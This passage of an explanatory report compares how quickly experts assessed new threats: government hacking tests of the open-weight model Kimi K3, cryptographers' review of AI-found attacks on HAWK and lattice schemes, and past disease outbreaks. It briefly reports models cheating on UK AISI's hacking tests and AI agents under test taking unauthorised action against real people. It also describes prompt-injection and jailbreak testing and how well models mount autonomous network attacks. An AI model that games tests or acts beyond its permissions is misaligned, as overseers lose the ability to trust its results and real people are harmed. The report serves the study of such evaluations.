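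Shared methods are valuable, but the influenza laboratories also send one another viruses and agree on vaccine strains twice a year. The announcements about the AI network mention no duty to share models and no procedure for raising a joint alarm. China, whose companies make the leading open-weight models, is not a member, though it has a similar institute, according to The Star. Only two of the network's ten members took part in the Kimi K3 assessment.

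### Putting models on one scale

To compare models that have taken different tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures. On the scale it uses, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten:

odds of success = 10^((*a* − *d*)/400)

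Here *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the task's difficulty. In spring 2026 CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task of difficulty 800, DeepSeek's odds of success are 10⁰, or 1 to 1, so it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14 to 1, so it succeeds about 93 per cent of the time.

The same evaluation shows why governments need their own tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing the results, and some were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained its model on the answers to those.

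### Kimi K3 in two tests

The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and must build the most powerful attack it can. A similar skill led Google's Project Zero to shorten its deadlines. Each flaw has 16 milestones, and the score is the percentage the model reaches, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

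In the second test, The Last Ones, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. UK AISI built the network and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps from reconnaissance to full control. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

The table compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, and with the most capable American models. The figures come from UK AISI and CAISI, except for the American ExploitBench score and GLM-5.2's score of zero, which come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

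| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model reached arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 could score 32 per cent without ever reaching the highest level because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, such as making the program crash. Its failure to reach that level on any of the 41 flaws is fairly strong evidence of a real limit under those test conditions. If Kimi K3 could fully exploit 7 per cent of such flaws, the chance of failing on all 41 would be 0.93⁴¹, about 5 per cent.

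In April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on the simulated network and Mythos Preview averaged 22. If the testers ran the network the same way in July, Kimi K3 did slightly better than Opus 4.6, which was released about five months earlier.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so six and seven times. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Even a low rate could be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. At 10 per cent, for example, 20 attempts would give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). Attempts are also cheap. A full-length run with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

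Real networks would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which has a route to the end built in, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the one success does not show how reliably Kimi K3 could attack real companies. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody had given it access and told it to.

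Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers ran the American models with their outer safeguards off, so the comparison shows each model's capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

These results were enough for a first decision. Kimi K3 was better at hacking than earlier open-weight models but not as good as frontier models, so a government could reasonably keep its existing security advice instead of declaring an emergency. The timing was useful too, because nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public. But neither institute could make Moonshot delay the release, so the main benefit was a few days' notice for defenders.

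### What seven days left out

The assessment covered only hacking, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone. Other models' overall scores came from more tasks in more areas, so Kimi K3's had a wider margin of error. UK AISI and CAISI attribute the small selection of tests to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", without giving details. One possible reason is that sending private tests to another company's servers would expose them. CAISI had avoided the developers' own servers when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek.

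With GLM-5.2, CAISI could download the parameters and run the model on servers it controlled. It finished that assessment 22 days after the model's release, and had time to do much more:

- It ran nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science and mathematics.
- It hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether they could take over the model when it worked as an assistant.
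- It asked for help with cyberattacks and sensitive biology, both directly and with 30 publicly known tricks for getting round a model's refusals.
- It reproduced two of the developer's own results, to check that it had set the model up correctly.

The last item is easy to skip in a hurry, but a misconfigured model can look much weaker than it is. The Kimi K3 assessment does not mention such a check.

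Testing more subjects might also have given a different picture of Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it partly on the output of Anthropic's models, as a White House adviser alleged. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so that output would have taught Kimi K3 much more about programming than about attacks. If this speculation is right, Kimi K3's hacking score is a poor guide to its other abilities.

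Some of the scores are also less certain than they look. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's full report and about 24 per cent in the Kimi K3 assessment. The assessment does not explain the difference, which is about three times CAISI's standard error of 0.9 points for the first score and so is probably not due to chance alone. Kimi K3 still scores higher, but its eight-point lead may depend partly on how the institutes ran the test.

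A short first assessment is defensible. France's AI institute advises testers with limited resources to identify which decision their results will inform, then start with light tests and test further only if those find something. That approach requires a second round, though. UK AISI said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the parameters were public. The joint assessment was updated on 12 August, but UK AISI's list of posts up to late October includes no separate follow-up on Kimi K3.

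### Whether the tests understate open-weight models

One criticism of UK AISI's tests is that they don't reveal everything an open-weight model can do, because a model may need unusual settings or many tokens to reach an answer. Kimi K3 might have reached the 100-million-token limit while it was still making progress. If so, its result depended on its token use as well as its skill.

UK AISI partly agrees, writing in its comparison of open and closed models that its setup "likely slightly underestimates open weight models' maximum capability" because it had not tried to find the best settings for each one. It was writing about GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the reason probably applies at least as much to a model tested in a week. UK AISI has also found that raising the token limit changes how capable models appear. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached 100 million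 tokens.

Small choices in testing can noticeably change a model's scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with a prompt recommended by the developer, Z.ai, the model's mathematics scores rose by 5 to 10 per cent, even though the prompt only told the model how to lay out its answers.

"Slightly" is therefore hard to verify. An extra 5 or 10 per cent would not close the gap on ExploitBench, where the leading American models scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3. It could matter more in the simulated attack, where one missed step can block every later step. The institutes give a token limit for the simulated attack but not for ExploitBench, so outsiders cannot judge whether a limit contributed to the zero out of 41.

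Tests can also overstate a model's abilities, because a model may pass by finding a shortcut instead of using the skill being tested. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its hacking tests.

Defenders need to know how soon today's frontier hacking skills will appear in a model that anyone can download. UK AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Defenders have less time than that if UK AISI underestimates open-weight models, so it would be prudent to plan for the short end of the range.

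### From release to publication

The table compares how quickly assessments of four models were published. The date for Mythos Preview comes from The Star, which reports that UK AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

| Model | First public date | Assessment published | Days | Tested by | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | CAISI | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, censorship |
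| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 13 April 2026 | 6 | UK AISI | Hacking |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 | CAISI | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, safeguards, resistance to hijacking |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | Both | Hacking |

The figure for Mythos Preview is not a fair measure of speed. Anthropic announced the model as part of Project Glasswing, without a general release, and gave UK AISI access for testing. The institute has tested models before release since early 2024, so it probably had this one before 7 April. Its work may therefore have taken several weeks, mostly before the public knew the model existed. Early access doesn't make the work faster, but it is still an advantage because the findings came out when people needed them.

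The figures for Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 have the opposite problem, because they include time after the testing. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, so at least 12 of the 36 days went to writing, review or waiting. CAISI (2026) gives 8 July as the completion date for the GLM-5.2 assessment, nine days before publication. The full report is dated 8 July but quotes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it on the day of publication.

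The Kimi K3 assessment is the best evidence that an institute can assess an unfamiliar model within a week, because neither institute reports having had early access. It was quicker than the GLM-5.2 assessment, but it also involved fewer tests, two institutes shared the work, and the coming release of the parameters gave them a deadline. The four cases can't show which of these, if any, explains the difference in speed.

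### Access depends on the developer

UK AISI and CAISI can test a closed model only if its developer agrees. Some developers have good reason to cooperate, because the testers find weaknesses that the companies missed. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. The testers also have to keep the companies' trust. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that in July, AI agents under test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute then began tightening its controls.

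No law requires American companies or agencies to act on CAISI's findings. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested Mythos or Fable days before, and the government reportedly briefed CAISI's director on the technical results. Transformer found that these tests had little influence on the decision, which senior officials and business leaders fought over. Similarly, in 2011 Japan's government ordered evacuations without using the hourly forecasts it received.

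Even with full access, the institutes could not assess every kind of threat equally well. They can compare a new model with several years of hacking results, but they have less to compare it with in other fields. CAISI announced a partnership with the company Scale AI in February 2025 to build new tests. The first, a set of 600 chemistry questions, appeared 20 months later, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts had to supply the questions, and specialists with doctorates then reviewed them. CAISI is also taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. A model that suddenly became good at designing toxic chemicals would probably take longer to characterize than Kimi K3 did.

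### American limits on publication

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second American testing system. Under the order, the treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA must develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Participating developers are asked to give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to selected "trusted partners". That would be long enough for an assessment as broad as that of GLM-5.2.

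A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, responded to the report with a letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", since open results help companies and researchers.

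Any pause was short for Chinese models. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and its Kimi K3 results six days later, and NIST has since listed an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The public has relied on UK AISI for independent government results on the strongest American models, including the hacking results it published for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring.

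The government has not published the threshold for a covered model or the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Some secrecy is justified, because developers can train models on published test questions, which makes the scores meaningless, and a detailed hacking test could help attackers. Canada's AI institute recommends disclosing a test's purpose and method but withholding dangerous details. By that standard, test questions should clearly be withheld, but it is less obvious that the threshold should be.

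The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects mainly to the NSA's double role. The agency's director helps set the standard and then makes the final decision on whether a model meets it, and no outside expert can notice a mistake. Secrecy also limits what other countries can learn. UK AISI can't check its results against classified American ones unless the NSA shares them, whereas South Africa and Botswana were able to check their Omicron genomes against each other's.

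## Cryptographers reviewing code-breaking results found by AI

A mathematical attack found by an AI model is easier to examine than the model itself, because a cryptographer can check the proof or run the program without using the model. Cryptographers checked two of Anthropic's results this way in 2026, one published in July and the other in November. In December, US agencies announced further discoveries by AI companies, but outsiders could not check them because the companies and agencies kept the details secret.

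### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature scheme lets a computer confirm that a message or website is genuine. A large quantum computer could break most of the schemes now in use, so the US standards agency NIST is collecting replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. It publishes each candidate, invites anyone to attack it and runs a public mailing list for the results. The Hacker News reports that nine candidates reached the third round in May 2026, including one called HAWK.

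HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Mythos Preview model found a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that an extra symmetry in this grid would make the secret key easier to recover, but nobody had found a usable one until Mythos Preview did.

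The attack cut the expected work for HAWK-256, a small version the designers provided as a target, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's program should complete the attack in less than four hours on a large server. The estimate for the smaller of the two full-size versions fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ steps, which is still far too much work for any attacker.

On 28 July, Anthropic published the attack on HAWK and announced it on NIST's mailing list. When The Hacker News checked the list on 29 July, nobody had replied. Later that day the HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme. The team explained that simple repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive.

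The public part of this took one day, but the HAWK team had known about the attack for at least four weeks. Anthropic shared it with them in June, as is usual in coordinated disclosure, and they helped verify it. The Hacker News found no independent reproduction on 29 July, so the forum's speed remains largely untested. The designers' confirmation is still strong evidence, since they had good reason to look for a mistake. Other specialists also took an interest at once. Within a day, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, discussed the results in a blog post, *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026).

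### The November assessment

On 16 November Anthropic shared results about lattices with several cryptographers from what became known as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG advises on how to disclose a break in a cryptographic system and how to tell the people affected. Its 21 members work at universities and companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and serve in a personal capacity.

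The public learned of the group on the weekend of 28 and 29 November, when Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to its website. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that Weis then described the group as independent of Anthropic. The website did not explain how the group chose incidents to review or whether it had any formal authority.

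The group published its assessment on Monday 30 November, the day Anthropic released the results. The main result is an attack on structured lattices, which have a repeating pattern that makes cryptography more efficient but gives attackers something to exploit. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards use these lattices: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures.

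CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack does not threaten either standard at present. It would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number far larger than the about 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe, would be far too few to break the smallest versions.

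The attack is important because the number of steps it takes grows much more slowly with the size of the lattice than in older attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a lattice of size *n*, while the new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ *n*)²). At *n* = 256, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2¹²⁸⁰, so nobody would use the new one. At *n* = 65,536, the old attack takes 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps and the new one only 2⁵¹²⁰. Making the structured parts of a lattice larger therefore adds much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep those parts at size 256 and use more of them to increase security.

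The group left open whether anyone could make the attack practical. It expected improvements soon but did not know whether they would reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It treated some recent attacks on structured lattices that build on an OpenAI result as a separate matter.

CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort. It advised organisations to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics and make each scheme easy to replace. It also wanted NIST to standardise more alternatives, even if they are less efficient.

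The assessment's last recommendation was that AI companies report what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Anthropic told the group that it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and the group counted this as meaningful evidence that such lattices are secure. But a failed search is reassuring only if it was thorough, and outsiders cannot judge that without a record of what was done.

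### Why two weeks were enough

The reviewers already knew the subject well. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research had helped design the systems that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA. He and another member, Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan, had helped introduce one of the mathematical problems that the new attack targets. Like WHO's advisers on virus variants, some members were therefore judging a threat to their own work. That could bias them towards reassurance, but they had published their reasoning, and others could check the papers.

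They also had a baseline, because NIST's standards specify the exact size of every version and cryptographers had spent years estimating the computing resources the best known attacks on them would need. The group only had to make the same estimate for the new attack. It used AI models to help, which may have saved time.

According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), Anthropic released four papers, one on the attack and three whose results support the security of lattice systems. Their proofs came already checked because they are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The reviewers could therefore concentrate on what the theorems meant for real systems, which Lean cannot determine.

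Another of Anthropic's July results shows how slow checking can be without such help. Mythos Preview took about a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The attack required too much computation to run in full, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers, so experts would probably have been quicker.

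The size of the gap also made the November verdict easier to reach. If the group had overestimated the number of operations in the attack by a factor of a trillion trillion, or about 2⁸⁰, the attack would still need more than 2⁹²⁰. An attack close to the limit of what a government could carry out would require much more careful estimates, and two weeks might not be enough to make them.

Keeping the results private during the review allowed rumours to spread for two weeks, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA, an older system that protects much of the internet. The group's website made matters worse by listing a "forthcoming statement" with no text. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that Germany's information security agency announced on the morning of 30 November that it was reviewing claims about RSA. An agreed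 publication date and a sentence on what the statement did not cover might have prevented some of this.

### The discoveries that outsiders could not check

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). In a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" and told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two descriptions.

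Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some existing cryptography while testing unreleased models. These discoveries are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had told the US government and did not plan to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

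| | HAWK attack | Lattice results | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known private notice | HAWK team, June | Several cryptographers, 16 November | US government, date unpublished |
| Public announcement | 28 July | 30 November | 2 December |
| Material open to outsiders | Paper and working program | Papers and machine-checked proofs | None |
| Public verdict from outside the company | HAWK team, 29 July | CIRG, 30 November | Officials' statements only |

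*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the US government's AI testing centre about their progress in private talks that began in the summer. The NSA also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technical officer, called the discovery new and valid and saw no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). His assessment is the closest thing to a public second opinion, but he gave no evidence that others could examine.

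NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, said little. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to replace older systems faster and promised an earlier timetable for retiring the older standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST named no affected algorithm and seems to have been referring only to the lattice papers.

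Outside experts had to work from hints. On the day of the NSA's notice, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared the methods it told operators to remove with the agency's usual advice. He inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure many websites, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, while RSA might do as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA were affected. Companies deciding whether to fall back on RSA had conflicting advice from two well-informed people who couldn't show them the attack.

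The case for secrecy is stronger here than for an ordinary software flaw. A software maker can often prepare a fix within weeks, but replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, and a published method could help attackers throughout that time. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish replacing their own cryptography until the first half of 2027. Still, the officials could have named the affected algorithms without revealing the method. Withholding the names left ordinary operators unsure which algorithms were affected and, if Valsorda's inference is right, concealed little from foreign intelligence agencies, which can read an NSA notice just as closely.

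Outside review may become harder still. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering security clearances for sensitive work in the AI industry and a right to see important findings first. It is unclear how widely the rules would apply. At least five of CIRG's 21 members list only institutions outside the United States, so a clearance requirement for reviewers could exclude a good part of the group. According to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026), the agency said on 8 December that it was not slowing AI.

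### A new group or an old community

CIRG could be surge capacity that produced a useful answer within two weeks. Its name and website became public only at the end of November, its first statement concerned results that some members had received on the 16th, and it had no published procedure for choosing cases. But CIRG has not given a founding date, so its members may have agreed to work together before Anthropic approached them.

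The members' history suggests instead that the group is an existing community under a new name. Some of them had worked together for more than a decade, and NIST's competitions had given cryptographers regular practice in attacking one another's designs. Green, who had discussed the HAWK attack in July, was among the 21. The HAWK case also shows that the community could handle an AI-found attack before the group was publicly known. HAWK's designers checked the attack, and NIST's list was available for announcing the result.

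The second reading better explains the speed of the technical work, because nobody could have trained lattice experts or produced years of cost estimates in a fortnight. The group itself seems to have added mainly public communication, which may have been easier to set up at short notice. The HAWK team had to satisfy other specialists, while CIRG wrote partly for companies that needed to know whether to change their plans.

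Neither explanation accounts for Anthropic's decision to share the results. No rule required the company to approach the cryptographers, and they had no right to see the results. Two days after the assessment, the agencies announced the other discoveries. The group and the wider community already existed by then, but experts without access still had to guess which algorithms were weak.

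## Whether the networks explain the speed

Most of the experts who characterized a new threat within days had at least part of a standing network, but so did several who were slow. The table rates ten cases on the six things a standing network may supply. The ratings are judgements, and "partly" covers arrangements that were incomplete or failed when needed.

| Case | Steady feed | Access agreed in advance | Baseline | Trust and permission to share | Convening rule | Money and practice | Days from first report to first official judgement |
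|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhia after the dam broke, 2023 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Under 1 |
| Morris worm, 1988 | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Under 2 |
| Log4j, 2021 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| Omicron, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 7 |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 7 |
| Alpha, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | 10 |
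| Lattice attack, 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | 14 |
| New coronavirus, 2020 | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | 20 |
| SARS, 2003 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | 29 |
| SPEEDI forecasts, 2011 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Under 1, but without the forecasts |

The starting points differ slightly. The times for Alpha and Omicron run from the day scientists noticed the unusual genomes, and the time for Kimi K3 from its release. The time for SARS runs from China's first report to WHO until WHO's global alert, and the time for the 2020 coronavirus from the day WHO learned of the outbreak until China confirmed that the virus spread between people. The times for the worm, Log4j and lattice cases run until the experts reached their own verdict, because no official judgement came sooner.

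In the first five cases, experts gave a usable answer within seven days. All five had at least part of a baseline and people who knew one another and could share what they found. Only some had a steady feed, a convening rule or money. An access agreement matters most when somebody can withhold the specimen. Experts can sometimes manage without one, as they did with the worm, which copied itself onto their machines, and Kimi K3, which Moonshot had already released.

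The cryptographers who reviewed the lattice attack had a baseline and trusted contacts but still took two weeks, so having both was not enough to guarantee speed. Ten hand-picked cases also can't show what caused the speed. The claim that the networks explain it is better tested on cases that might disprove it.

### Eleven laboratories in a weekend

The response to severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), an often fatal pneumonia, shows how quickly officials can build a network for a new disease. WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003) dates the first known case to 16 November 2002, in China's Guangdong Province. China first reported the outbreak to WHO 87 days later, on 11 February 2003.

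WHO telephoned leading laboratories over the weekend of 15 and 16 March, and all of them agreed to help. By Monday 17 March it had a network of 11 laboratories in nine countries, according to WHO (2003). The laboratories compared results in daily teleconferences and posted microscope pictures and test protocols on a secure website. They had agreed to use one another's data only for the joint project and to get permission before passing it on, which let academic rivals exchange unpublished results.

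Many of the relationships in the SARS network existed before it did. WHO modelled the network on the influenza network and looked for laboratories that had already worked on WHO's international investigations. The members in Rotterdam and Paris were national influenza centres. Laboratories in Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Atlanta and London had worked on the H5N1 bird flu virus in 1997, and all four places had a laboratory in the SARS network. *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* (Heymann and Rodier, 2004) describes how influenza laboratories had also been testing specimens from a patient in Hanoi before WHO assembled the group. The 11 laboratories were surge capacity, but WHO could recruit them in two days largely because it already knew which laboratories to ask.

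Their first lead was wrong. On 20 March, WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) announced that research was focusing on the paramyxoviruses, the family that includes measles and mumps. The next day the University of Hong Kong reported growing a different virus from two patients. Patients' blood contained antibodies to this virus, but blood donated long before the outbreak did not, which showed that the virus had not been common in the population.

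An American laboratory identified the virus as a coronavirus on 23 March, six days after the network started. Proving that it caused SARS took longer, because some patients also carried a paramyxovirus. Scientists in Rotterdam infected monkeys with each virus separately and with both. The coronavirus alone caused the full disease, while the paramyxovirus caused only a mild cold. The network announced its conclusion on 16 April, 30 days after it began work.

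Those 30 days were only a fifth of the 151 days between the first known case and the announcement. More than half of those 151 days had passed before China first reported to WHO.

The influenza network may even have contributed to the early delay. Heymann and Rodier, who worked at WHO, recount that it went on alert in late November 2002 after media reports of an influenza outbreak in China. WHO asked China for information twice in December and was reassured by the reply, which covered 23 influenza viruses, all but one of them type B, and case numbers that looked normal for the season. Investigators later concluded that Guangdong had probably had simultaneous outbreaks of influenza and SARS. The laboratories' influenza findings were correct, but they made SARS easier to miss.

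### The genome held back in January 2020

Laboratories in China decoded the virus that causes COVID-19 much faster than the SARS network had identified its virus, but the rest of the world had to wait for the result. The dates below come mainly from an Associated Press investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), and from the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*.

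| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | A commercial laboratory has most of the genome |
| 28 December | A Beijing virologist sends a sequence to GenBank, an American public database |
| 31 December | WHO headquarters learns of the outbreak from a post on ProMED, a disease-reporting website |
| 2 January 2020 | The Wuhan Institute of Virology has decoded the virus |
| 5 January | Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai has decoded it too |
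| 9 January | WHO announces that China has provisionally identified a new coronavirus |
| 11 January | Zhang's team publishes the genome on a virology website |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |

China's National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. Its officials later said they wanted to prevent an accidental release and to get consistent results from four state laboratories. That is a reasonable argument for controlling samples, but a weak one for withholding a genome, which is only a text file. Government laboratories shared their sequences only after Zhang had published his. The day after he published, the authorities ordered his laboratory to close for "rectification", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese laboratory that first shared coronavirus genome with world ordered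 to close*.

Because of the delay in publishing the genome, researchers in Bangkok who found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. WHO published a protocol for a PCR test on 13 January, two days after the genome became public, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021).

The Associated Press used later Chinese data to estimate that the outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January. If growth was steady, the outbreak grew by a factor of roughly 4.4 to 5.5 (100^(9/28) to 200^(9/28)) in the nine days between the Wuhan institute's result and the genome's publication. Publishing the genome on 2 January would have given laboratories nine more days to find cases, though it would not have prevented all of that growth.

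GenBank, an American database, also missed a chance to help. South China Morning Post's *China delayed publication of Covid-19 gene sequence in early days of pandemic* cites a US health department letter about the sequence that Lili Ren submitted to GenBank on 28 December. GenBank was a permanent channel with expert staff, but they checked submissions for technical quality, not for their importance to public health, and nobody there had the job of recognizing a dangerous new virus. The staff asked Ren to resubmit the sequence, received no reply and never published it. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee used the episode mainly to attack the Chinese government, but also criticized the monitoring of GenBank.

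WHO had a convening rule and a treaty, but it could not make China share data. The treaty, the International Health Regulations, requires a country to notify WHO of a serious event and then keep supplying accurate and detailed information. China appears not to have notified WHO before WHO asked about the outbreak, which it had seen online. In an internal meeting, WHO's representative in China complained of getting information 15 minutes before state television broadcast it.

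China still told the world sooner than it had in the SARS outbreak, when it waited more than two months. The stronger regulations that WHO's members adopted after SARS may have helped, but better sequencing and faster online leaks are equally plausible reasons.

### Answers that arrived late or went unused

Other networks had useful information that did not inform decisions in time. Britain's sequencing consortium took 79 days to notice Alpha. Japanese officials ignored hourly SPEEDI forecasts when they ordered evacuations, so faster forecasts would have made little difference. Even a clear official warning can have little effect. The Independent Panel found that most countries did not respond adequately after WHO declared COVID-19 a global emergency on 30 January 2020.

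### What the 7-1-7 data measure

The 7-1-7 target for detecting, reporting and responding to outbreaks allows a more systematic test. Bochner and colleagues worked with health officials in five countries to reconstruct the dates of 41 serious events from 2018 to 2022. The officials used existing outbreak reports, filled gaps by asking people who had taken part, and met for a day in each country to check the results. They also listed what had slowed each stage (bottlenecks) and what had sped it up (enablers).

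The table compares their results with those from Thailand, which *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports.

| Target met | Five countries, 2018–22 | Thailand, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection within 7 days | 54% | 85% |
| Notification within 1 day | 71% | 73% |
| Early response within 7 days | 49% | 83% |
| All three | 27% | 50% |

Thailand assessed every event that met its national criteria, while the five countries chose a small number of serious ones, so Thailand's higher figures don't prove that its system is better.

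In the five countries, 61 per cent of the bottlenecks to detection were in health facilities or the community. The most common bottleneck to notification was that whoever had detected the event did not tell the right authority. At the response stage, the main obstacle was a lack of ready resources, followed by late laboratory results and shortages of supplies such as vaccines and protective equipment. Responders took their first action within a day in 80 per cent of events, but found it much harder to complete all seven actions.

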